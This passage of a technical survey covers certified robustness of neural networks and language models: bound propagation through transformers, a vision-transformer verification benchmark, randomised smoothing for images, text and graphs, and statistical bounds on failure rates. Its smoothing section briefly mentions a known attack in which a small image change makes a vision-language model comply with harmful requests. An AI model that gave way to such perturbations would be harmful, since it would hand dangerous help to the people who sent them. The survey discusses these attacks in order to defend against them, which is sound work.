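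Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation, so its bounds become huge when the lower bound on the standard deviation is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues cap them using the fact that if d numbers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, none can be larger than √(d − 1). For the language model GPT-2 small, whose vectors have length 768, the cap is 27.7, which is loose for numbers whose typical size is 1.

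### From single bounds to branch and bound

In 2020, Shi and colleagues developed a method that computes bounds through self-attention layers to prove that the correct label stays more probable than the others, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023). *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presented DeepT, which uses multi-norm zonotopes. These can also limit a group of a zonotope's shared symbols jointly, for example by requiring their squares to add up to at most 1, so they can represent an L2 ball exactly. The survey describes DeepT as a method for larger transformers and for synonym substitutions.

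*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) extended certification to edits that change a sentence's length. In a decoder-only transformer, the type that most language models use, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The paper showed that one such layer is equivalent to a two-layer recurrent network, so certification can again reuse the hidden states of shared beginnings.

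GenBaB, a method from the α,β-CROWN team, extends branch and bound from ReLUs to general nonlinear functions, so it can also split the inputs of products and exponentials. In the example with x = y, splitting at 0 leaves one case where both factors lie between 0 and 1 and another where both lie between −1 and 0. In each case, one of the McCormick bounds is xy ≥ 0, so the spurious −1 disappears.

Splitting helps less here than it does for ReLU. Once a tool has fixed a ReLU's sign, the neuron is exactly linear, but a product stays nonlinear however often the tool splits its ranges. The largest gap between a product and its McCormick bounds is a quarter of the rectangle's area, so halving both ranges in the example reduces the gap from 1 to 0.25, and further splitting shrinks it but never closes it. There are also many products to split, since GPT-2 small multiplies about 3.9 million pairs of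 uncertain numbers in its attention layers for a 20-token sentence.

### The vision-transformer benchmark

VNN-COMP includes a transformer benchmark proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. Its two networks classify colour images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes. One network has two layers and the other has three, with three attention heads per layer. They have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of GPT-2 small. Ladner and colleagues report that the creators made the networks shallow and narrow because vision transformers are difficult to verify. The creators also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training because it uses constants. The networks classify only about 60% of images correctly.

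In each of the 200 instances, every pixel value can change by 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, and the tool has 100 seconds. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the properties. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that came tenth in the main track, reported proofs of all 200.

Both results could be correct, since one sound tool may prove more than another. The benchmark cannot settle whether they are, because its creators removed every image for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. (They also removed those that a simple CROWN-like method could prove.) Other tools are unlikely to expose a false proof by finding a counterexample in 100 seconds where such a thorough attack failed. A program that printed "unsat" every time without analyzing the networks would also have reported 200 proofs. The creators warn that the benchmark may not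 expose unsound verifiers.

Other evidence about ACT is mixed. It checks its computed bounds against sampled runs of the network, which can reveal errors only at the sampled points. In the main track, ten of its results were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. It did not enter the benchmark with hidden counterexamples, whose networks contain no attention layers in any case. A vision transformer with hidden counterexamples would be a better test, as would proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, 123 is the safer figure because two tools agree on those properties.

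### Three attempts at a larger scale

Several groups tried in 2026 to apply these methods to much larger networks. Zhang and colleagues certified the behaviour of attention heads in GPT-2. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verified single layers of five language models. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the computation between two graphics processors. *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026) works towards enclosing shapes for large GPT models.

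| | Attention in GPT-2 | Single layers of language models | A very wide network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 124 million parameters, with one test at 355 million | 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters in the full models | 1.1 billion weights in one hidden layer |
| Input set | Each number in each token's embedding changes by up to 0.0005, 0.001 or 0.002 | The smallest box around a layer's values for several paraphrases of a sentence | Each input changes by up to 0.01 |
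| Property | The token that receives the most attention stays the same | The layer and a simpler stand-in differ by at most δ | Limits on a single output |
| Cost | About 45 minutes per example at 355 million parameters | A median of 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer, on a laptop | 26.8 GB of memory, or 13.5 GB on each of two processors |

None of these properties concerns what a language model writes.

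### Attention heads in GPT-2

Earlier research had found two heads in GPT-2's first layer that respond to repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences in which a name occurs twice. For changes of up to 0.0005, they proved that the token one head attends to most stays the same in all 60 sentences. They proved this for the other head in only one sentence. With changes of 0.001, they could still prove it for the first head in 95% of the sentences, and with 0.002 they could certify neither head.

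These input sets contain no other sentence. Zhang and colleagues estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the change needed to reach the nearest different token. The certificates therefore cover small numerical disturbances inside the model, which a user cannot cause by typing different words.

For deeper layers, the guarantee is also weaker because it relies on an estimated error. The method replaces all the preceding layers with a linear function and adds an error term to cover the difference. Zhang and colleagues have a formula for a rigorous limit on this error, but in practice they estimate the error from samples and multiply the estimate by 1.5 or 2 for safety. On a small four-layer transformer, the rigorous limit was at least 75 times the sampled estimate. Samples can miss the worst case, so certificates that use the estimate are not proofs in the same sense as those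 for ACAS Xu. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless describe all their results as sound, and attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials.

The certified rate also drops in the larger model. At 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks failed to break 90.9%. If the error estimates hold, the true share of robust cases lies between these figures.

### One layer at a time

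Researchers who want to understand a language model often train a simpler network to imitate one of its layers. Only a few of the simpler network's neurons are active at once, and each neuron has a readable label, such as "mold growth and health implications". The labels are informative about the layer only if the two networks compute almost the same thing. Ladner and Althoff therefore computed an upper limit δ on the difference between their outputs for all inputs in a box.

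The stand-ins have one very wide hidden layer, with 131,072 neurons for Llama 3.2 1B, a language model from Meta. An ordinary zonotope would need a new symbol for each of these neurons, giving a table of about 17 billion coefficients. Ladner and Althoff avoid building this table. Their tool computes the bounds on the hidden neurons directly from the input box, then multiplies the matrices before and after the hidden layer into a single 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, so a laptop is enough to run it.

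The bounds are useful only for small boxes. The table gives the median δ that the bounds could verify for one stand-in at layer 6 of GPT-2, when every input to the layer may change by the same amount.

| Largest change to each input | Verified limit on the difference |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 68 |
| 0.1 | 320 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 |

Increasing the change in the inputs from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the limit 160 times larger. A limit of 51,200 is useless in practice. At layer 1, differences of about 1 are already as large as the changes that adversarial inputs cause in the model itself. At layer 6, a box that holds the paraphrases of a typical sentence must extend 0.69 in its widest direction, though less in the others. Retraining the stand-in to have tight bounds lowered the limit for such boxes by about 90%.

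Together, these proofs do not verify the whole model. Ladner and Althoff obtained each box by running a few paraphrases through the model and recording the values at that layer, so another paraphrase may produce values outside it. To verify the whole model, they propose proving that each block's outputs stay inside the next block's input box. The boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2, and enlarging them makes the bounds much looser.

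### Splitting the work between processors

Bound propagation normally keeps all of a network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds in the memory of one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways to split this memory load between two processors.

In tensor parallelism, each processor stores and computes half of every layer, which halves the peak memory, as the table of the three attempts shows. The processors would have to communicate constantly to compute good bounds for the neurons in between, so the program uses simple intervals there. With two layers, the final bounds matched those from a single processor almost exactly. With six layers, they were off by about 750, so they were still sound but too loose to be useful.

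The alternative is to divide only the storage of the weights. Each processor collects a layer's full weights just before using them and deletes them afterwards. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical, but peak memory falls by only 34% to 39%. With this method, Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof for a CIFAR-100 image classifier using branch and bound.

They also found that during branch and bound, the adjustable slopes that α-CROWN stores for each neuron take up more memory than the weights, and neither method was designed to divide the slopes. So it can be feasible to verify a network with a billion weights in a single layer, while a smaller but deeper network may need too much memory.

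### Switches inside a network

In some networks, the input determines which parts run. In many large language models, for example, a small router in each layer sends each token to a few of the layer's sub-networks, called experts. A tiny change to the input can send a token to a different expert, and the output then changes abruptly.

If the bounds show that the router always makes the same choice, the tool can ignore the other experts. Otherwise it has to check every possible choice. Ten tokens with two possible experts each give 1,024 combinations in one layer, and attention then mixes the results.

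The stand-ins for Llama contain a similar switch, because they keep only the 32 largest of their 131,072 hidden values and set the rest to zero. A smaller case shows how Ladner and Althoff bound it. Suppose a network keeps the two largest of these four values and adds them up:

| Value | Range | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 to 6 | Always |
| B | 2 to 4 | Sometimes |
| C | 3 to 3.5 | Sometimes |
| D | 0 to 1 | Never |

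Exactly one of B and C is kept, so together they add at most 4. Treating them as independent would allow 7.5. The method's lower limit for their contribution is 0, but the true minimum is 3. The limit is too low because the method allows for either value being dropped without using the fact that the larger one is always kept.

For Llama's first layer, replacing one word with a synonym left 5,336 values undecided. The verified limit on the difference was 0.225, about four times the largest difference that attacks found. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, all but 35 values were undecided, and the verified limit was about ten times what attacks found.

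Researchers sometimes avoid a switch by changing the network. For VNN-COMP's database benchmark, they trained one large network to replace several. The original design is a learned index, which predicts where a database stores the record with a given key. The property to be verified limits the prediction error.

VNN-LIB 2.0 could probably express the original design, since it allows several networks in one specification, but the 2026 benchmark still used the larger network. A counterexample would be a key for which the first network selects a particular second-stage network and that network's prediction is too far off. Both conditions are linear inequalities on outputs, so an index with 100 second-stage networks would need 100 queries, one for each. Using one query per second-stage network works because the index makes only one selection, whereas a language model with experts makes one for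 every token in every layer that has experts.

### Can white-box methods reach large language models?

White-box methods verify a network by computing with its weights. *Lumos* calls this approach "fundamentally incompatible" with modern language models and instead bounds failure rates by sampling a model's replies. The paper argues that white-box methods do not scale, lose too much precision, need weights that companies keep secret, and cannot keep up with new architectures. It adds that some failures are inevitable because the space of inputs is so large.

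Secret weights hinder outsiders, but not the company that trained the model or anyone who studies an open-weight model. New architectures are also less of a problem because the library behind α,β-CROWN automatically derives bounds for networks, including transformers, that are built from operations it supports. Unusual operations still make the bounds less precise, as happened with Llama's stand-ins.

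The objection about scale is partly out of date, because tools can now bound a layer with a billion weights, or one layer of a 2.6-billion-parameter language model. Precision is the harder problem. α,β-CROWN did not prove 77 of 200 properties for the smallest possible change in brightness, even on vision transformers with 76,000 parameters. Ladner and Althoff hope to verify entire language models eventually, but agree that current verifiers do not scale to them.

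Better bounds would not address the point about inevitable failures. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2 predicted a different next token in 21% of cases. GPT-2 is not locally robust to synonyms on those sentences, so even a perfect verifier would report a counterexample. White-box verification of a language model therefore also depends on finding useful properties that the model satisfies.

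## Guarantees from random noise

Bounds computed layer by layer become too loose for large transformers. Randomised smoothing instead runs the network on many noisy copies of one input and returns the most common answer, without analysing individual layers. The size of the majority determines how far the input can move before the answer could change. Center smoothing and several of the certificates for multi-modal networks extend this method.

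### The theorem

Take any classifier f and an input x, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give for such a noisy copy. Let p be the probability of that class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is more than one half, g returns the same class for every input whose L2 distance from x is less than

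R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84.1% and 2.33 for 99%.

When an attacker moves x, the cloud of noisy copies around it moves too, without changing shape. The proof uses only p, so it must cover the worst classifier with that p, the one whose majority shrinks fastest as the cloud moves. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, so only noise along the direction of movement matters. If 99% of the cloud is on the correct side of the boundary, the boundary is 2.33σ from x, and any shorter movement leaves more than half of the cloud on that side.

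If a classifier has a flat boundary, R is the exact distance to it, so no formula that uses only p can guarantee a larger radius. The theorem assumes nothing else about f, which may be a transformer or even a program that makes random choices. A tester only has to run f and count its answers, so the method works even if the weights are secret or the layers are unusual.

### A certificate for the vote

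The theorem applies to g, the vote over noisy copies, and not to the plain network f. Suppose f misclassifies exactly one image within the radius. Random noise practically never produces that image, so the vote is nearly unanimous and the certificate for g is correct, but f still gives the wrong answer for that image. Certifying an input with noisy copies therefore provides no guarantee if f is deployed on its own.

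The deployed system therefore has to classify many noisy copies of every input and take a majority vote. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to classify an image using 100 copies. Their program abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker may be able to make it abstain even within the certified radius, by finding a change to the input that leaves the majority only just above one half.

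The network also has to recognise noisy images, so they trained it on them. These are their results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| σ | Correct on the unchanged image | L2 radius | Correct and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture.

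### How large the radius is

With σ = 0.25 and p at least 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could use all of this to change a single value by 148 of the 255 brightness steps. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, though, and spreading the change evenly over all of them leaves

0.58 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0015

for each, which is about 0.4 of one brightness step. The noise itself is far larger. Its standard deviation is 64 steps per value, and its total L2 length is about 97. Only the part of the noise that points in the attacker's direction counts towards the radius.

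The same L2 radius covers larger changes to each value in a small image, because the image has fewer values. In the vision-transformer benchmark, where every value may change by one step, the largest permitted change has an L2 length of only 0.22. A vote with p of at least 0.81 at σ = 0.25 would cover it, but the proof would apply to the smoothed network, not the original.

### How the number of copies limits the radius

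Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it from n noisy copies and uses a lower limit that holds with a chosen confidence. Even if all n copies give the same answer, p could be slightly below 1. With 99.9% confidence, the best possible lower limit is 0.001^(1/n), and this caps the radius:

| Copies, all with the same answer | Lower limit on p | Largest radius | Largest radius for σ = 0.25 |
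|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |

Certifying the radius of 0.58 in the example takes at least 688 copies that all agree. Going from 1,000 copies to 100,000 takes a hundred times as much computation and raises the cap on the radius by only about half. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Using that many would take a great deal of computation for a model that writes a paragraph for each copy.

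### What smoothing still requires

Smoothing works with any network, but it has one requirement for the inputs and one for the outputs. For inputs, the noise must suit the distance measure, so that inputs a short distance apart produce nearly the same distribution of noisy copies. Gaussian noise does this for L2 distance. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes how, more generally, other kinds of noise give guarantees for other kinds of change.

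The set of possible answers has to be small enough for one answer to get a clear majority of the votes. If the network outputs a different sentence for every noisy copy of the input, each sentence gets one vote and no answer can be certified.

### Deleting and hiding words

Gaussian noise makes no sense for words, so Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, delete words at random instead. Suppose each copy of an email loses each word with probability 90%, and an attacker has replaced r of the words. With probability 0.9^r, a copy loses all the replaced words, and it is then identical to a copy of the original email. The attack can therefore affect at most a share 1 − 0.9^r of the votes. In the worst case, all of these move from the leading class to the runner-up, so the answer cannot change if the leader is ahead by more than

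2(1 − 0.9^r).

A certificate for six words requires a lead of about 94 percentage points. Seven words would require more than 100 points, so no certificate can cover more than six edits at this deletion rate. The same limit applies to inserted and deleted words, because a copy doesn't show where words are missing.

*CERT-ED* used RoBERTa, a transformer with over 100 million parameters, with 4,000 copies per text and 95% confidence:

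| Task | Average words | Words deleted | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

For spam, the median equals the cap, so at least half of the emails have the largest radius that the deletion rate allows. The certificate for a typical email covers more than 10³⁸ texts, far too many to check one by one. Certificates for film reviews are weaker, perhaps because a single word such as "not" can decide whether a review is positive. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *AdaptDel* that the number of edits is only a proxy for a change in meaning.

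*AdaptDel* raises the deletion rate for longer texts, so each copy keeps roughly the same number of words. At a rate of 97%, the formula above would allow up to 22 edits. The proof is harder because inserting a word now also changes the deletion rate. The method increased the average certified radius by more than 50%.

An earlier method, RanMASK, hides random words behind a blank instead of deleting them. This preserves the length of the text, so inserting one word voids the certificate. According to *MaskPure* (2024), hiding 40% of the words in short news articles gave RanMASK a median guarantee against one replaced word, with 96.2% accuracy. Hiding 90%, which leaves about four words visible in a 38-word article, raised the guarantee to five words and lowered accuracy to 91.1%. *RobustMask* (2025) uses random masking in the same way to protect search rankings.

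For a large language model, every masked copy needs another call to the model. *CluCERT* (2025) tries to reduce this computation. It computes the radius on a filtered version of the text, so the certified number of changes applies to that version, not to everything the user typed.

### Noise on graph edges

For graphs, the noise can add and remove edges at random. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) flips the connection between each pair of nodes with a fixed probability. On Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers in seven classes, its smoothed classifier was correct and certified for 55% of papers when an attacker could add or delete five edges, and for 49% when the attacker could change 15.

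Flipping every pair with the same probability works poorly on most real graphs, because nearly all pairs are unconnected. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, calculate that flipping 1% of the pairs in a version of Cora adds about 28 random edges per node, when the average node has only six real ones. They therefore use separate rates, such as 40% for deleting an edge and 0.002% for adding one. This preserves the graph's structure but gives much weaker guarantees against added edges, which most attacks use.

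*AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the heavier noise and repairs each noisy graph before classifying it, using the similarity of the nodes' features to guess which edges are real. The certificate remains valid after the repair because the theorem holds whatever the classifier does with a noisy copy. The method also discards votes in which the classifier has low confidence, which required a new proof. On Citeseer, a similar network with six classes, the two changes raised certified accuracy against up to 20 inserted edges from 14.7% to 72.6%.

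The lower figure is worse than random guessing among six classes. The classifier's accuracy without any attack was also 14.7%, which suggests that the noise had made its answers almost independent of the graph. The improved certificates cover only changes to edges, so they do not hold against an attacker who can also alter the features that guide the repair.

### Turning replies into classes

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to models that answer in free text. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image, leaves the prompt unchanged, and uses an oracle to assign each reply to a class. For content moderation, the classes are "harmful" and "harmless". For a robot, they are a fixed list of actions such as "gripper open". For general questions, a second language model compares each new reply with the earlier ones and adds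 a vote to the first one with the same meaning. If none matches, the new reply starts its own class.

Oracles make mistakes, so the share of votes that the tester counts, q, may differ from the true share p. Seferis and colleagues consider two classes and an oracle that mislabels replies from either class with the same probability ε, which is below one half. Then

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, and therefore p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

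If the oracle labels 95% of the replies harmless and errs 3% of the time, the true harmless share is about 97.9%. Such errors make a majority look smaller than it is, so a tester who doesn't know ε can use q in place of p and get a radius that is safe but smaller than necessary. Correcting for ε is riskier, because an overestimate of ε makes the radius too large.

The result depends on the oracle being equally likely to mislabel harmless and harmful replies. Suppose only 40% of the replies are harmless, and the oracle labels all of these correctly but labels half of the harmful ones harmless. It then labels 70% of the replies harmless, although its error rate is 30%. The method would certify "harmless" for a model that usually gives harmful replies. An attacker might also find an image that leads to replies the oracle tends to mislabel.

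The original theorem still gives a narrower guarantee without any assumption about errors. The model and the oracle together form one classifier, so the oracle's majority verdict cannot change within the radius, though that verdict may be wrong.

### Certifying with fewer replies

To reduce the cost, Seferis and colleagues derived an approximate rule for how the average radius depends on the number of samples n:

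radius with n samples / radius with unlimited samples ≈ 1 − 1.64z/√n,

where z is 3.29 for 99.9% confidence. The rule assumes that nearly all inputs have a p of at least 0.7. It gives 46% for 100 samples, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. A tester can use it to decide how many samples to take, but the guarantee itself still comes from the counted votes.

They tested LLaVA 1.6 and Llama 3.2, two open vision-language models, with Google's Gemma 2 as the oracle. The prompts were 40 harmful requests, such as asking how to rob a bank. In a known attack, a small change to the accompanying image makes the model comply instead of refusing. The certificate guarantees that no image change within the radius can make the majority verdict "harmful".

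With σ = 0.5, LLaVA's average radius was similar to that of image classifiers. Using 100 samples instead of 10,000 roughly halved the radius and reduced the certified share of prompts by about 15%. Halving the radius is a substantial loss, although Seferis and colleagues describe the loss from using far fewer samples as minimal. On four A100 processors, 100 samples took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38. At least one prompt had no certificate because most of the model's replies were harmful even without an attack.

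The certificates cover changes to the image only, and Seferis and colleagues leave changes to words and characters to future work.

### Many replies in one class

The class "harmless" includes a polite refusal, a correct answer, a wrong answer and a description of the noise in the picture. A certificate still holds if the reply changes from one of these to another. In the moderation setting, the smoothed system produces only a verdict, so the certificate does not cover a reply the model writes for the unaltered image.

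Smaller classes would say more about the reply, but they split the vote. Suppose the driving assistant gives these replies to noisy copies of a scene:

| Reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Turn right | 40% |
| Turn right after the bus | 30% |
| Turn right slowly | 20% |
| Other replies | 10% |

If the first three count as one class, p is 90% and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 0.64, ignoring sampling error. The certificate then allows "turn right after the bus" to become "turn right", which could cause a collision. If all of them count separately, no reply has a majority. A more general version of the theorem also uses the runner-up's share, but gives a radius of only 0.07.

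Comparing replies by meaning still requires this choice. A language model may label the first reply as equivalent to both the second and the third, but label the second and third as different from each other. The classes then depend on which reply comes first, but the theorem requires the same classes for every noisy copy.

### Changing the image and the text together

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a model against simultaneous changes to an image and its text. Separate certificates for the image and the text do not cover such changes, as in the example with a camera and a microphone.

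The method adds Gaussian noise to the image and replaces some tokens with random ones, then finds the least favourable classifier for both kinds of noise together. As in the original theorem, a single threshold describes this classifier, so the computation takes less than a second after the votes are counted.

They tested LLaVA-Guard, which labels image-text pairs as safe or unsafe, on memes that are hateful only when the picture and caption appear together. The attacker may change the image and append tokens to the text. On 100 examples that at least one of the compared methods certified, the average guarantee covered 3.07 added tokens. With one added token, the average image radius was 3.76, compared with 3.99 for a certificate that covers the image alone.

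These radii are large partly because the system labels an input unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies are judged unsafe, rather than requiring a majority. The certificate protects only the unsafe label. With σ = 1 and no change to the text, an input for which half of the copies are judged unsafe gets an image radius of 3.9 under this rule and zero under a majority vote. The disadvantage is that one unsafe verdict in 20,000 copies is enough to block a harmless meme.

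The guarantees are much weaker if the attacker can replace tokens anywhere in the text. They cover only 0.33 tokens on average, because one or two words often determine whether a meme is hateful. Even when the attacker could only add tokens at the end, the method certified almost nothing against five added tokens, which is only a few words. Each example took about 500 seconds on an H100 processor, almost all of it spent running LLaVA-Guard 10,000 times.

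## Measuring and bounding a language model's failure rate

Certificates based on random noise cover the neighbourhood of a single input. A company about to release a language model has a wider question, which is how often the model will fail across everything people ask it. For a model that writes free text, "never" is rarely a realistic answer. The tester therefore tries to show that the model fails at most a certain share of the time on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, instead of proving that it never fails on a stated set. The quantity to bound is

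p = probability that the reply to x is unacceptable,

where x is a prompt drawn at random from the distribution. If the model also chooses its tokens at random, p averages over those choices as well.

### Statistical certification

To bound the failure rate p, the tester draws n prompts independently from the distribution, has an oracle judge one reply to each, and calculates a confidence interval from the number of failures, usually the Clopper–Pearson interval (1934). Its upper limit is the failure rate at which observing that many failures or fewer would have a small, chosen probability, and its lower limit is the rate at which observing that many or more would have the same probability.

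The calculation is simplest when there are no failures. If the failure rate were p, all n replies would be acceptable with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 299, this is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. After 299 replies without a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. In a two-sided interval, half of the 5% goes to the lower limit, so the same upper limit requires 368 replies. The table gives the number of samples for other limits.

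| Limit on the failure rate | Samples for 95% confidence | Samples for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 6.9 million |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra samples, but each tenfold reduction in the limit on the failure rate takes ten times as many. At ten seconds per reply, one machine would need almost a year to generate three million replies. The tester also needs more samples if any of them fail. Establishing the 1% limit with 95% confidence takes 473 samples if one fails and 773 if three do.

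The tester also has to choose the number of samples in advance. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time passes about 1 in 20 batches of 299 samples. If the tester keeps running new batches and reports only the first one with no failures, this model has a better than even chance of passing within 14 batches.

### The worst prompt and a changed distribution

A failure rate is an average, so it doesn't limit what happens on any particular prompt. A rate of 1% could mean that the model fails one time in a hundred on every prompt, or that it always fails on one prompt in a hundred. In the second case, an attacker who finds such a prompt succeeds every time. Even with a certified rate of one in a million, the model could always fail on a prompt that the distribution rarely produces.

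A low failure rate can also produce many failures. A model with a 1% failure rate that answers a million requests a day fails 10,000 times a day.

A certified limit on the failure rate weakens if the distribution of prompts changes after testing. If no prompt becomes more than k times as likely as before, the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of k. For example, if 2% of the test scenes were rainy but half of the real ones are, rainy scenes are 25 times as likely, and a certified limit of 1% becomes 25%. If the test contained no rainy scenes, it gives no limit for them. Few testers know k, because they would need to know how people will use the model.

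### Prompts from graphs

Defining the distribution is much of the work. It has to produce varied prompts that make sense and whose replies an oracle can judge. *Lumos* presents a programming language for this task. The user describes the possible scenarios as a graph, whose nodes might be diseases, questions or objects on a road. The program draws a random subgraph and inserts its labels into a template to form the prompt.

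One example uses PrimeKG, a medical graph with over 100,000 nodes and four million edges. The program draws a drug, a disease it treats and a disease whose patients must not take it. If it draws metoprolol, hypertension and asthma, the prompt becomes "Which drug treats hypertension and is contraindicated for asthma?" The graph also supplies the right answer, so the oracle only has to compare strings.

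Another example certifies whole conversations. It uses a graph whose nodes are questions meant to elicit harmful replies and whose edges connect questions with similar meanings. The program walks through three connected questions, and the model answers each with its earlier replies in context. Each conversation is one sample and passes only if all three replies are safe. In a variant, the walk moves towards the harmful goal when the model complies and away from it when the model refuses.

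For images and sound, the program calls outside tools. The statistics require independent samples from one unchanging distribution, so *Lumos* requires that these tools keep no memory between samples and behave the same way throughout. These requirements rule out an oracle that stores its earlier verdicts or one that its developer updates during the test.

### The driving study

The *Lumos* study of driving assistants uses a small graph of road objects and weather. For each sample, the program randomly selects a scene from this graph, such as a car with a barrier ahead in heavy rain. Scenic, a tool that turns scene descriptions into concrete layouts, and the driving simulator CARLA then produce the image. The model receives the image with a question about right turns. The selected scene determines the correct answer, which the oracle compares with the model's reply by string matching.

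The researchers tested two small open models, Llava-1.5-7B from 2023 and Qwen2-VL-7B from 2024, on three questions in two kinds of weather. They report 200 samples for each combination. The table gives 95% intervals for the share of correct replies.

| Question | Model | Clear noon | Hard rain at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
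| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

(The stated sample size may be slightly wrong. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on right turns in clear weather was 83.2%, which would be 166.4 correct replies out of 200. It would fit 208 out of 250.)

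*Lumos* describes the result for right turns in rain as a critical safety failure, with at least 90% of replies "incorrect and unsafe". The road is always clear in these scenes, so the replies that are incorrect by the study's standard are those that advise against turning. In the published example, Qwen2-VL does so because visibility is poor. An assistant that refused to turn whenever it rained would be useless, and stopping unexpectedly can be dangerous, but most people would not call this reply unsafe.

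The results on the stopping question are more worrying. In one scene, Llava's answer was that the road was clear when a barrier stood directly ahead. Its score of 19–30% in clear weather is worse than the 50% it would get by always giving the same answer, if barriers and empty roads are equally common. Both models did better on this question in the rain. One possible explanation is that rain makes them more likely to give cautious answers whatever is ahead, which would help when there is a barrier and hurt when the question is about a clear right turn. Separate results for scenes with and without a barrier would distinguish this from better perception, which the intervals alone can't do.

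### Do the images represent real roads?

The certificate covers scenes the simulator generates, at the frequencies the program gives them. Whether it applies to real roads depends on how closely the images resemble what a car's camera would record. Simulated rain may lack the drops on the lens, the glare and the spray from other vehicles, or it may look artificial enough to cause errors in a model trained mostly on photographs. The failure rate on real roads could therefore be higher or lower than in simulation.

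The language confirms that a tool returns the right type of data but not that the data are correct. If the simulator placed a barrier outside the camera's view, the program would still require the model to say that the car must stop, and it would count a sensible reply as a failure.

More samples would narrow the interval around the failure rate in simulation, but they would not make it a better estimate of the rate on real roads. That would require photographing real junctions in similar conditions and comparing the models' accuracy on the photographs and the simulated images. A few hundred photographs would be enough to detect a large difference. The two models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are useful mainly for demonstrating the method.

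### A tree of possible replies

Statistical certification usually samples one reply per prompt, but a model that chooses tokens at random may answer the same prompt safely a hundred times and then harmfully. Anyone who has the model's weights can calculate the probability of any given reply directly, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

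*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a language model gives an acceptable reply to one prompt. The tool builds a tree in which each branch adds a token, and it uses an oracle to judge the complete replies. Suppose the acceptable replies found so far have a total probability of 0.6 and the unacceptable ones 0.3. The remaining 0.1 belongs to branches that the tool has not explored. The probability of an acceptable reply is therefore between 0.6, if all of those branches turn out to be unacceptable, and 0.7, if all are acceptable. These bounds have no confidence level because the method involves no random sampling.

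Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate the search with a toy model that writes computer commands. The user asks for a list of all files, and the oracle rejects any command that contains "rm" (delete), "chmod" (change permissions) or the name of a password file. The first token is "ls" with probability 0.60. Given "ls", the next is "-la" with probability 0.60, and the command then ends with probability 0.83, so the complete command "ls -la" has probability 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.83 = 0.30. After eight runs of the model, the tree contains the following:

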